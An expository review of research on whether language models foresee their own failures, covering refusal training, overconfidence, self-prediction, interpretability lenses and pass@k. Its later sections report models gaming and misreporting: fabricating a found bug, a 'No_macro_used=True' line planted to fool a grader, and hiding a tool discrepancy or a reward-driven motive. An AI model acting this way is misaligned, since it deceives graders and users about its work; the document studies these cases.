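Guan and colleagues sorted the failures into three patterns. In 57 to 68 percent of failures, the model gave an answer that looked plausible but contained an error. In one case, it used the number 6 twice, then stated that it had used each number once. In another 30 to 40 percent, the model kept trying new combinations, sometimes until it reached its token limit. In the rest, it repeated the same steps in a loop. These loops fell from 13 to 2 percent of failures as the problems got harder, while plausible wrong answers became more common.

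Some models recognized their errors but kept trying. One labeled a sum "Final Correct Expression (Verified)", then noted that the result was still not the target of 151 and tried again.

Guan and colleagues then compared Qwen3-32B's refusals with its ability. They counted a problem as solvable if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts. Even with the instruction to admit defeat, in 20 percent of cases the model answered a problem it couldn't solve, and in 3.4 percent it gave up on one it could. As the problems got harder, the share of unsolvable problems that it declined fell from 100 to 30 percent, while the share of solvable ones that it declined rose from 0 to 10 percent.

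Not all the wrong attempts were futile, however. A problem that the model solves in 40 percent of its attempts counts as unsolvable here, but trying it is sensible if wrong answers carry no penalty, and the prompt didn't specify one. The false claims about the answers are harder to defend, because a model can try a problem and still report honestly that its result misses the target.

### Training a model to stop

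To teach models to stop, Guan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same scoring for factual questions, with the confidence threshold at 50 percent. Because models seldom refuse, Guan and colleagues also turned each failed attempt into an example of refusing. They kept the reasoning up to the final answer, replaced the answer with an apology and a summary of what the model had tried, and gave the new version a reward of 0. The model could then learn that stopping was better than giving the wrong answer.

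The table compares this method with two others. The ordinary reward gives −1 for anything except a right answer. In the imitation method, the model copies a fixed set of right answers and suitable refusals. The figures are rounded percentages of all problems, calculated from the paper's accuracy and error rates. The models trained only on Countdown, so Sudoku tests whether the training carries over to a different puzzle.

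| Model and training | Countdown: right | Wrong | Declined | Sudoku: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 60 | 26 | 14 | 47 | 47 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward | 64 | 36 | 0 | 43 | 48 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 59 | 7 | 34 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to stop | 61 | 3 | 36 | 46 | 23 | 31 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 63 | 29 | 8 | 51 | 40 | 10 |
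| Qwen3-14B, trained to stop | 67 | 0 | 32 | 45 | 20 | 35 |

The 14 percent in the first row seems to conflict with the paper's statement that untrained models never refuse. The two experiments may have used different prompts.

Training with the ordinary reward removed nearly all of Qwen3-8B's refusals on Countdown, as expected from the policy gradient when declining earns no more than a wrong answer. Imitation seemed to work on Countdown, but it taught the model a habit of refusing, and on Sudoku the model declined almost every puzzle and solved none. Training to stop transferred to Sudoku much better, though about a fifth of the answers there were still wrong.

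With the new rewards but without the converted examples, Qwen3-14B learned to decline about a quarter of the Countdown problems, while Qwen3-8B declined fewer than 1 percent, even when a refusal earned 0.5. Guan and colleagues blame the rarity of refusals, which gives training little to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model initially refused more often than the larger one.

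Training reduced the models' correct answers only modestly. The share of Sudoku puzzles that Qwen3-14B declined rose by about 26 percentage points, while the share it answered correctly fell by 6 points and the share it answered wrongly fell by 20. Judging by its scores, Qwen3-8B declined about 19 percent of the questions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Declining at random would have lowered its accuracy by about 11 points. Its answers also became a quarter shorter. On Countdown, accuracy rose slightly, though for Qwen3-8B it rose less than with the ordinary reward.

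These models stop selectively, but that doesn't necessarily mean they predict failure. They give up after thousands of tokens of failed attempts, which they can access in their own reasoning, so a rule such as "decline after many failed attempts" might produce much the same results. A model that predicted failure could decline much earlier.

### Jobs that cost money to fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models make this decision before starting work. They first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most ranked the tasks better than chance: they tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although Claude models improved with each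 generation.

In the main experiment, the model worked as a software contractor and was offered nine jobs in a row. For each one, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The record of earlier jobs stayed in the conversation, including the result of each one it had accepted.

To make half of the jobs ones the model could do, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They built one sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable jobs. A model that accepted every job or declined every job would break even on average. A model that could tell the two kinds apart perfectly would make an average of 50 cents per offer.

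This design should have made the choice fairly easy, since it left out tasks that only some models could solve. A model could also do well by judging how hard a task is for models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities. As with the probes for difficulty, it is easy to confuse judging a task's general difficulty with knowing one's own abilities.

The models were still overconfident. Their average estimates stayed above 50 percent through all nine offers, even though they failed half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth offer. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets.

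Claude 3.5 Sonnet made most of this gain by accepting fewer jobs, and became no better at ranking them by its chance of success. Suppose a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts 100 jobs and succeeds at 50, it earns nothing. If it declines the 50 it rated least likely to succeed, and succeeds at 35 of the rest, it earns $35 − $15 = $20. Its estimates for individual jobs are the same in both cases, but its threshold for accepting a job is higher in the second. The prompt's instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful may have caused some of this.

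Barkan and colleagues could predict nearly all the decisions from whether the model's estimate was above a cutoff, which they let vary with the model's profit so far. A cutoff of 50 percent would maximise expected profit, but the models' cutoffs were generally higher, so they conclude that the models are risk-averse. A model with a cutoff of 80 percent, for example, treats losing $1 as four times as important as gaining $1. But a model would show the same cutoff if its stated estimates were too high and its decisions partly corrected for that. Most models became less cautious once they were more than $2 in debt, despite their recent failures.

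### Confidence during a long job

A model might predict its success on a long job more accurately once it has started. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks. Each gave a model up to 70 commands to fix a problem in existing software, and the model estimated its chance of success after each command. The model couldn't earn a reward by quitting, so the experiment measures its forecasts but not whether it would act on them.

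All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their rankings of the tasks more accurate. But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and later in the job their rankings were less accurate than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking the tasks as they worked, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than those that didn't.

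Models can also be overconfident after they finish a job. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Google's Gemini gave itself an average 77 percent chance of having succeeded, but it succeeded only 22 percent of the time. Asking models to look for bugs in their work tended to produce the most accurate estimates, though these were still too high. So a model's confidence depends partly on how someone asks for it, and a model that never looks for how it might fail has little reason to stop.

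### Which tasks models prefer

The contractor could only take or decline a job, but in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two tasks. They took 1,500 random pairs from a varied set and told five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to pick one task and do it, then stopped each model before it began the task. In separate conversations, the models had rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each task. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When they made the same choice twice, the chosen task's rating was 12 points higher on average.

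In their explanations, the models linked high motivation to challenge and interest. They gave low ratings to tasks they called tedious or repetitive, such as counting to a billion, and to tasks they said they couldn't do. The ratings therefore don't suggest a general dislike of difficulty. Writing out 1,023 disk moves is closer to counting to a billion than to solving a hard problem, so the ratings fit the idea that models cut the Tower of Hanoi short because of its length. The ratings need not reflect anything like boredom, since models could have learned to describe repetitive work this way from human writing.

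Models also strongly avoided a task when a sentence before it said that it was probably too difficult for them and that their effort would make no difference. They were avoiding a predicted failure, but the prediction came from the prompt, not from the models. They may also have chosen the other task because they treated the sentence as an instruction.

### Whether the price of failure matters

In studies that measure both attempting impossible tasks and giving up on solvable ones, models usually quit or decline too rarely. They attempt Countdown problems they can't solve far more often than they give up on ones they can, and they take on too many jobs, though failures make some models more selective. But imitation training taught Qwen3-8B to decline nearly every Sudoku puzzle, and models may also stop too early when an answer is long and repetitive.

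There is much less evidence about whether models respond to the size of the penalty for failure. As with Kalai and colleagues' thresholds, a higher penalty should make a model require a better chance of success, such as more than 50 percent when failure costs $1 and more than 75 percent when it costs $3. Barkan and colleagues used only the $1 penalty, so their results show that some models respond to having failed, but not whether they respond to the size of the penalty. The models that Guan and colleagues trained to stop received the same penalty for every error, so that training would not teach them to be more careful with a medical dose than with a number puzzle.

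Nahum and colleagues found that models chose one of two tasks more often when it carried a $1,000 reward, and also when it carried a punishment. A model trying to avoid punishment for failing would be expected to choose that task less often, unless it took the punishment to apply to skipping the task. The experiment didn't vary the size of the reward or compare the models' choices with their chances of success. It therefore shows that mentioning stakes affects which task a model picks, but not that the model weighs those stakes against its chance of failing.

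To avoid errors strategically, a model would have to weigh the penalty for failing against its chance of success. The contractor experiment could test for this as those thresholds do, by offering the same jobs at several penalties. But even a model that weighs the penalty would keep accepting jobs it should decline if it is overconfident. Suppose a job pays $1 and a model puts its chance of success at 85 percent when the true figure is 50. It should stop accepting once the penalty passes $1, but by its own estimate the job is worth taking until the penalty reaches about $5.67.

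## Whether a model says what it expects of itself

If a model fails half of its tasks but puts its chance of success at 85 percent, we can't tell why from that number alone. The model's internal forecast may be too high, or it may be about right and the stated number may have little to do with the forecast.

A model's account of why it changed course has a similar problem. Suppose a model sends 4,817 × 926 to a calculator because an internal signal indicates that its own arithmetic would fail, and a user asks why. The signal may trigger the calculator but be unavailable when the model answers questions about itself, so its answer can only be a guess. Or the signal may be available, but the model doesn't mention it unless someone asks. Or the model may give a false reason, such as a rule that it must always use a calculator. This need not be a lie, because a model without access to its real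 reason may still produce a plausible one.

### Predicting its own answers

If a model has access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has seen the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) tested this with pairs of models. The researchers recorded one model's answers to many prompts, then trained it on 30,000 questions about those answers. For example, one prompt asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The model answered "Togo", so it was trained to predict that the second character of its answer would be "o". The researchers trained a different model on the same kind of facts about the first, then asked both to predict, without writing out any reasoning, how the first model would answer new sets of prompts.

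In every pair of models that Binder and colleagues report, a model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Llama 3.1 70B's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour was 17 percentage points, though GPT-4o is generally more capable. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions followed the new behaviour, even though this training included no facts about the change.

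The ability was limited, and models had little of it without training. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33 percent, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer, to 49 percent. Models failed when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story. The training didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

Predicting an answer is also different from predicting that it will be wrong. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report a property of it, such as the second character. If Mistral 7B did this for A. A. Milne's birth year, it could correctly predict which year it would give without having any sign that the year was wrong. The method might work better for predicting that the model will change course, for example by calling a calculator. It would probably work worst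 on long tasks, because a model can't run through hundreds of steps before writing its first word.

### Stated confidence

A simpler test of access is whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal signals. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the two in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Using factual and mathematical questions, they asked each model how confident it was, trained probes on its activations from before it began to answer, and sampled ten answers to each question to see how much they agreed.

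Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the probes' readings, with a correlation of 0.09. It also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. The researchers also let the models choose between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass earned 0. Under this scoring, answering is better than passing when confidence is above two thirds, so a model that is 90 percent confident should always answer. But the models passed 27 percent of the time on questions where they had stated 90 or more.

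Stated confidence can still look well calibrated when it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the comparison below, 28 percent of the answers were right, so a model that stated 28 percent confidence every time would have no calibration error. It would also have no resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers given with low and high confidence. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each measure first and used the 842 questions for which they had all three.

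| Measure | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but only half the resolution of agreement among answers.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how consistent their answers were, but this doesn't show that they expected to fail and claimed otherwise. The probes predicted whether a model's answers would agree with one another, and a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. On most of the factual tests, the probes at the earliest layer where they worked did no better than a predictor given only the question's text. The models are also small and old by current standards. The results don't show whether the models lacked access to information about their consistency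 or just didn't use it. Researchers could investigate this by strengthening or suppressing an internal signal of success and checking whether the models' stated confidence changes.

### Words a model might say later

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds what a model is in a position to say. Such a tool makes access easier to study.

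Take the activations **h** at one token and one layer. A small change to **h** spreads through the later layers and changes the model's final activations, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. It gives the change in each final activation for a small change in each number in **h**. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the table over 1,000 texts and over pairs of positions in each text:

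J = average of ∂(final activations at position t′) / ∂(activations at position t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying **h** by J gives an estimate of how **h** typically affects the final activations. The model's last step then turns this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the lens's reading.

Averaging across texts separates the words a model could say from the particular use it is making of them. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Its representation of "spider" makes "8" more likely. In other texts the same representation has other effects, but it tends to make the word "spider" more likely in all of them. The average keeps this shared effect, while the others mostly cancel out. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also find words that the model might say well after the current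 token.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" for this question, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

Models also seem to depend on these patterns when they report what they are thinking of. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each item into a part made of lens patterns, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and the remainder. Replacing the lens-pattern part with another item's put that other item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they replaced the remainder.

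Other information can affect the output without being in this reportable form. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right point, so it must keep track of their length. But the lens showed no numbers while Claude did this, and altering the number patterns didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

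A signal of likely failure could work in the same way. A familiarity signal controls whether Claude declines a question about an unknown person. Claude might be unable to report this signal until someone asks why it declined. Researchers could compare the lens's readings when Claude declines and when it is asked why.

### Objections a model doesn't voice

Some of the lens's readings look like a model checking for errors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appeared when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. This shows that the model noticed an existing mistake, which is different from expecting to make one.

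Gurnee and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 on pairs of options with no accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, where it had a clear preference. They wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it liked less. Right after the choice, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when they had written in the option it preferred. The signal was also much weaker in the base model, which had gone through only pretraining.

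The model rarely voiced this objection. In 88 percent of cases, it went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen. When they inserted into its reply a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, it nearly always corrected the statement or ended the reply. So it could object to words in its own reply, but seldom did when they went against its preferences. The model seems to have had access to the conflict without mentioning it, but to confirm that it could report the conflict, the researchers would need to ask whether it agreed with its choice.

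In another experiment, researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but the lens usually showed the forbidden subject. "Damn" also appeared in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent in the base model, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent, compared with 17 percent. Neither appeared when researchers told the model to think about the subject.

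Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but acknowledge that the words may be a response to the instruction itself. If "damn" is a response to failure, it should be rarer when the model succeeds in suppressing the subject. Suppression almost never succeeded in this version of the experiment, so there were few such cases to compare with the failures.

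A case from pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to avoiding failure. The model had to find a bug in a codebase, failed, and decided to insert one and claim it had found it. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" when it wrote "add", before its text had mentioned any deception. But the model changed course because it had already failed, not because it expected to fail. This is also a single transcript, and the lens reading doesn't show that anything like panic caused the change.

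### When the account is false

A short list of words can suggest that a model is leaving something out, but it rarely shows what. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards a description for how accurately the activation can be rebuilt from it, whether or not the description is true.

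These descriptions can capture information that a model uses. For the couplet about a carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Steering Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two changed the rhyme about half the time, often to "mouse" or "house".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a case much like the calculator example. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The instructions said that the user couldn't see tool results, but that the model should report them accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

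The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and tracing its features supported this. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The answer was right, but a user would reasonably have assumed that it came from the tool.

Claude Mythos Preview gave a more plainly false account during training. It was told not to use macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the descriptions, this line was meant to mislead a grader, though the model mentioned no such plan in its visible text.

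Another experiment tested whether a hidden motive affected what a model did. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but told it in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the mention of a reward in its instructions, it always gave an odd number. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers carried a penalty, and steered the model to match. Odd answers became much more common, so a representation of the reward had influenced the choice. The model had no reason to expect a mistake here, but a model that strategically avoided errors could also leave out its reason.

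The descriptions often contain invented details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Claims about general themes are right more often than specific claims, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check a description's claims about the text, but they can't directly check its claims about the model's thinking. They are relying on one language model's report about another, which may also contain plausible but false reasons.

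### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues note that their lens finds only concepts that match a single token. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so "ERROR" doesn't reveal whose error it is or whether it has happened yet. The researchers can't make sense of some readings. They also warn that a well-practised behaviour may not use these patterns, as with the line breaks. The lens might therefore show nothing about failure when a model calls a calculator out of learned habit.

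*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects replies that Anthropic invited from outside experts. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives an imperfect view of it. His team reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, which he says may be due to replication mistakes or a weaker model. For questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?", replacing the answer worked better than replacing the unstated country, so this test gave little evidence of an intermediate step.

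Nanda expects many false positives and thinks the lens is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. He also warns that suppressing a pattern while a model writes freely may only stop it from writing certain words, which then changes the rest of the text.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible AI consciousness, accept that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single connected system. If they don't, a model might be able to report that it doesn't recognise a name but not that a calculation is likely to go wrong, and researchers would have to test each signal separately.

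The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache pointed out that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result. They asked for tests of whether these patterns represent a model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. The "damn" experiment partly answers this, but it involved an instruction the model was already failing to follow. A more direct test would check whether words such as "unsure" or "wrong" appear before a model begins an answer it will get wrong.

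### Training a model to reflect

If a model reasons silently with words it could say, teaching it what to say about a situation might change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They had the model begin ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku wrote the target replies with principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model only on those replies, not on examples of behaving differently in the tasks.

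They tested Haiku without any such questions. In one test, Haiku took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and made one up, and had to write a short progress report. Its average dishonesty score, where 0 is an open admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, Haiku's instructions contained a hidden directive to deceive the user, for example by playing down safety problems, and its score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

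After training, the lens showed more words such as "honestly" and "truth" before the model replied. Suppressing 176 patterns of this kind raised the score on the first test from 0.07 to 0.22, close to its level before training. On the second test, suppressing 63 patterns raised the score from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing only part of the improvement.

Nanda liked the experiment but thought it was weak evidence for the theory behind the lens, because other accounts of how models work could also have inspired it. Training a model on thousands of honest reflections might make it more honest in general, whether or not it reasons with words it could say. Suppressing the patterns had no effect on the untrained model in the first test, which suggests that the intervention doesn't make just any model dishonest. But the untrained model had fewer of these patterns to suppress.

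Researchers could use the same method to train a model to report its expectations. They could interrupt it before it answers and ask how likely it is to be right. The target reply should be the model's measured success rate on that problem. The model shouldn't write its own target replies, as Haiku did, because models' estimates are usually too high.

If the result with honesty carries over, this training would affect more than the model's answers to questions about itself. The model might also use a forecast it can report when it decides whether to call a calculator or take on a task. It might then avoid more errors, but it might also give up on problems it could have solved, so researchers would have to measure both.

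Researchers would also need to check that the forecasts draw on the model's own internal signals. As in Binder and colleagues' experiment, they could train a second model on the same success rates and test whether the first still predicts its own success on new questions better than the second does. They could then suppress the first model's internal signal of success without changing the question. If its forecast stayed the same, it would probably have learned only which questions tend to be hard.

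## What test scores miss when a model avoids hard routes

A capability test gives a model a set of problems and counts the right answers. If the model leaves a problem blank, or picks an approach that fails when another would have worked, the test counts that as a failure. Avoidance can therefore lower a model's score even on problems it can solve.

### A score of 56 and an ability of 68

Suppose a model attempts 70 of 100 problems and solves 56. It declines the other 30, but would solve 12 of those if it had to attempt them.

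- Score: 56/100 = 56%
- Accuracy on attempts: 56/70 = 80%
- Ability: (56 + 12)/100 = 68%

A model's ability is the share of problems it would solve if it attempted them all. If a model could solve 68 problems but skips enough of them to score below 60, it ranks behind a model that attempts everything and solves 60. Accuracy on attempted problems can instead overstate ability, because a model can raise it by skipping hard problems, just as a very short biography can score well on precision by making few claims.

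As with questions about unfamiliar people, the grading determines whether declining raises the score. If each wrong answer lost a point, this model would score 56 − 14 = 42 by declining the 30 problems and 68 − 32 = 36 by attempting them, even though it can solve 68 problems in both cases.

Blank answers at least show which problems to investigate. If the model instead answered all 100 problems but used a poor method on those 30 and got them all wrong, the test would record 44 wrong answers. The results wouldn't show that the model could have gotten 12 of those 44 right by choosing a better method.

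Real tests can also combine other kinds of failure in one score. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) followed one coding test's rule that a correct solution fails if the run costs more than $5. On a science test, they counted a provider's refusals as wrong answers. These rules make sense for comparing products, but they make the scores a poorer measure of ability.

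### Counting success over many attempts

One way to look past a model's usual choice is to let it try more than once. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Researchers don't know *p*, so they collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how many of the possible groups of *k* attempts contain a success:

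pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. The result for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model would solve a certain problem 40 percent of the time if it tried, but it tries in only one of every 20 samples and declines in the rest. It solves the problem in 2 percent of samples, but its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct, is 87 percent. If it tried in only one of every 10,000 samples, its pass@100 would be 0.4 percent. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal an ability that a model seldom uses, unless the model uses it so rarely that the samples are unlikely to include a try.

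With enough attempts, pass@k counts a problem as solved even if the model gets it right only once in a thousand tries, which is a generous measure of ability. Its practical value depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with good tests can find the one program in a thousand that works, but a patient asking for medical advice can't pick out the right answer that way.

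### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt. In 2025, researchers began to debate whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it rely on approaches that already worked some of the time. In the second case, training might also make the model drop approaches that work less often, and a single-attempt score wouldn't show the loss.

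*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did on 821 competition problems outside its training set as training progressed.

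| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but about 43 problems could no longer be solved within 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the original 7B model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model instead improved its results at every number of attempts.

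Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. They had another language model check the reasoning, and counted only answers that followed from sound steps. By this measure, a 32B model did better after training than before on AIME 2024 and 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Training made little difference on two easier tests and brought no improvement on a test with many physics problems.

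Luck can't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests. They also read the original 7B model's rare successes on AIME and found at least one sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge. But six problems are very few, and Wen and colleagues used a fairly small model as their checker, so neither check is decisive.

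*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes another reply, a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Models first learned functions such as f and g without seeing them combined as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions, and they could apply what they had learned in new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of subtasks a model can already solve.

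### Evidence from 2026

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 original models with their post-trained versions on agent tasks, giving each model 128 attempts per task. The original models often solved more tasks at least once. Post-training had seemed likely to add new abilities here, because ordinary text contains few examples of using tools over many steps. On a simulated shopping site, the original Gemma-4-31B solved 88 percent of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and failed the remaining 12 percent every time. The post-trained version solved 26 percent every time and failed 44 percent every time.

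The comparison between the original and post-trained models wasn't quite even. Oh and colleagues gave the original models a simple prompt and read their tool calls leniently, which helped those models a great deal on one of the three tests. They didn't do this for the post-trained models because it made their results worse. They also turned off the post-trained models' extended reasoning, so those models may do better in ordinary use. Developers rarely publish the full details of their training, so the losses may not all come from reinforcement learning.

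Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a 7B model to use a search tool and tested it on 100 questions that needed two linked searches. The trained model solved five questions that the original failed in all 64 attempts, and lost one. This is weak evidence of new ability, because the same model gained three problems and lost three in mathematics, which this training left out. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect, with a trained search agent doing better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen. However, the curves Yue and colleagues measured often crossed only well beyond sixteen attempts.

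Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a small model knew. They used arithmetic problems with disguised numbers. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others, the starting number. Versions of the model learned to work forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both ways. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the versions that knew one method levelled off at about 60 percent correct (forwards) or 50 percent (backwards). The version that knew both chose between them at random at first, but it learned to match the method to the problem and got at least 95 percent right.

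This learned avoidance is useful because the model learned to avoid whichever method was likely to fail on each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods, but the training did improve the existing ones when the problems got harder.

Some of the gain in a score may have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded a 1.5B model's mathematics answers both with and without a format requirement. Brief training raised the share of answers that were right and in the required format from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, but the share that were right regardless of format changed much less. Steering the original model with features that training had strengthened, most of them related to formatting, raised its score with the format requirement to 19.2 percent. Longer training also raised the share of right answers regardless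 of format, from 30 to 41 percent.

Qu argues that the effect of training depends on what a model can already do. If it sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution common. If it can do every step but never combines them, all its attempts fail and earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. In Qu's experiments with three small models, a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. A model that can't do the steps has to learn them first.

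This would explain much of the disagreement. It also fits the results of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results with one attempt and with 32. When the model had first learned to imitate solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent. Most of these studies used open models with at most 35 billion weights, so we can't conclude from them what much longer training does to the largest models.

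For testing, the most important result is the increase in the number of tasks that a trained model never solves. If the original model could solve a task, 128 failed attempts by the trained version don't show that the task was always too hard for it. Training may have removed the ability or only made the model stop using it.

### Ways to get a model to try

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The simplest method is to require an attempt, for instance by telling the model it must answer or by writing the first words of the answer for it. In the example of 100 problems, this would raise the score from 56 to 68. Requiring an attempt can overcome open refusals, whether the model refuses out of habit or because it expects to fail, since it blocks the refusal itself. It does not correct a poor choice of method. On a multiple-choice test, researchers also have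 to allow for luck, since a model guessing on 30 four-option questions would get seven or eight right on average.

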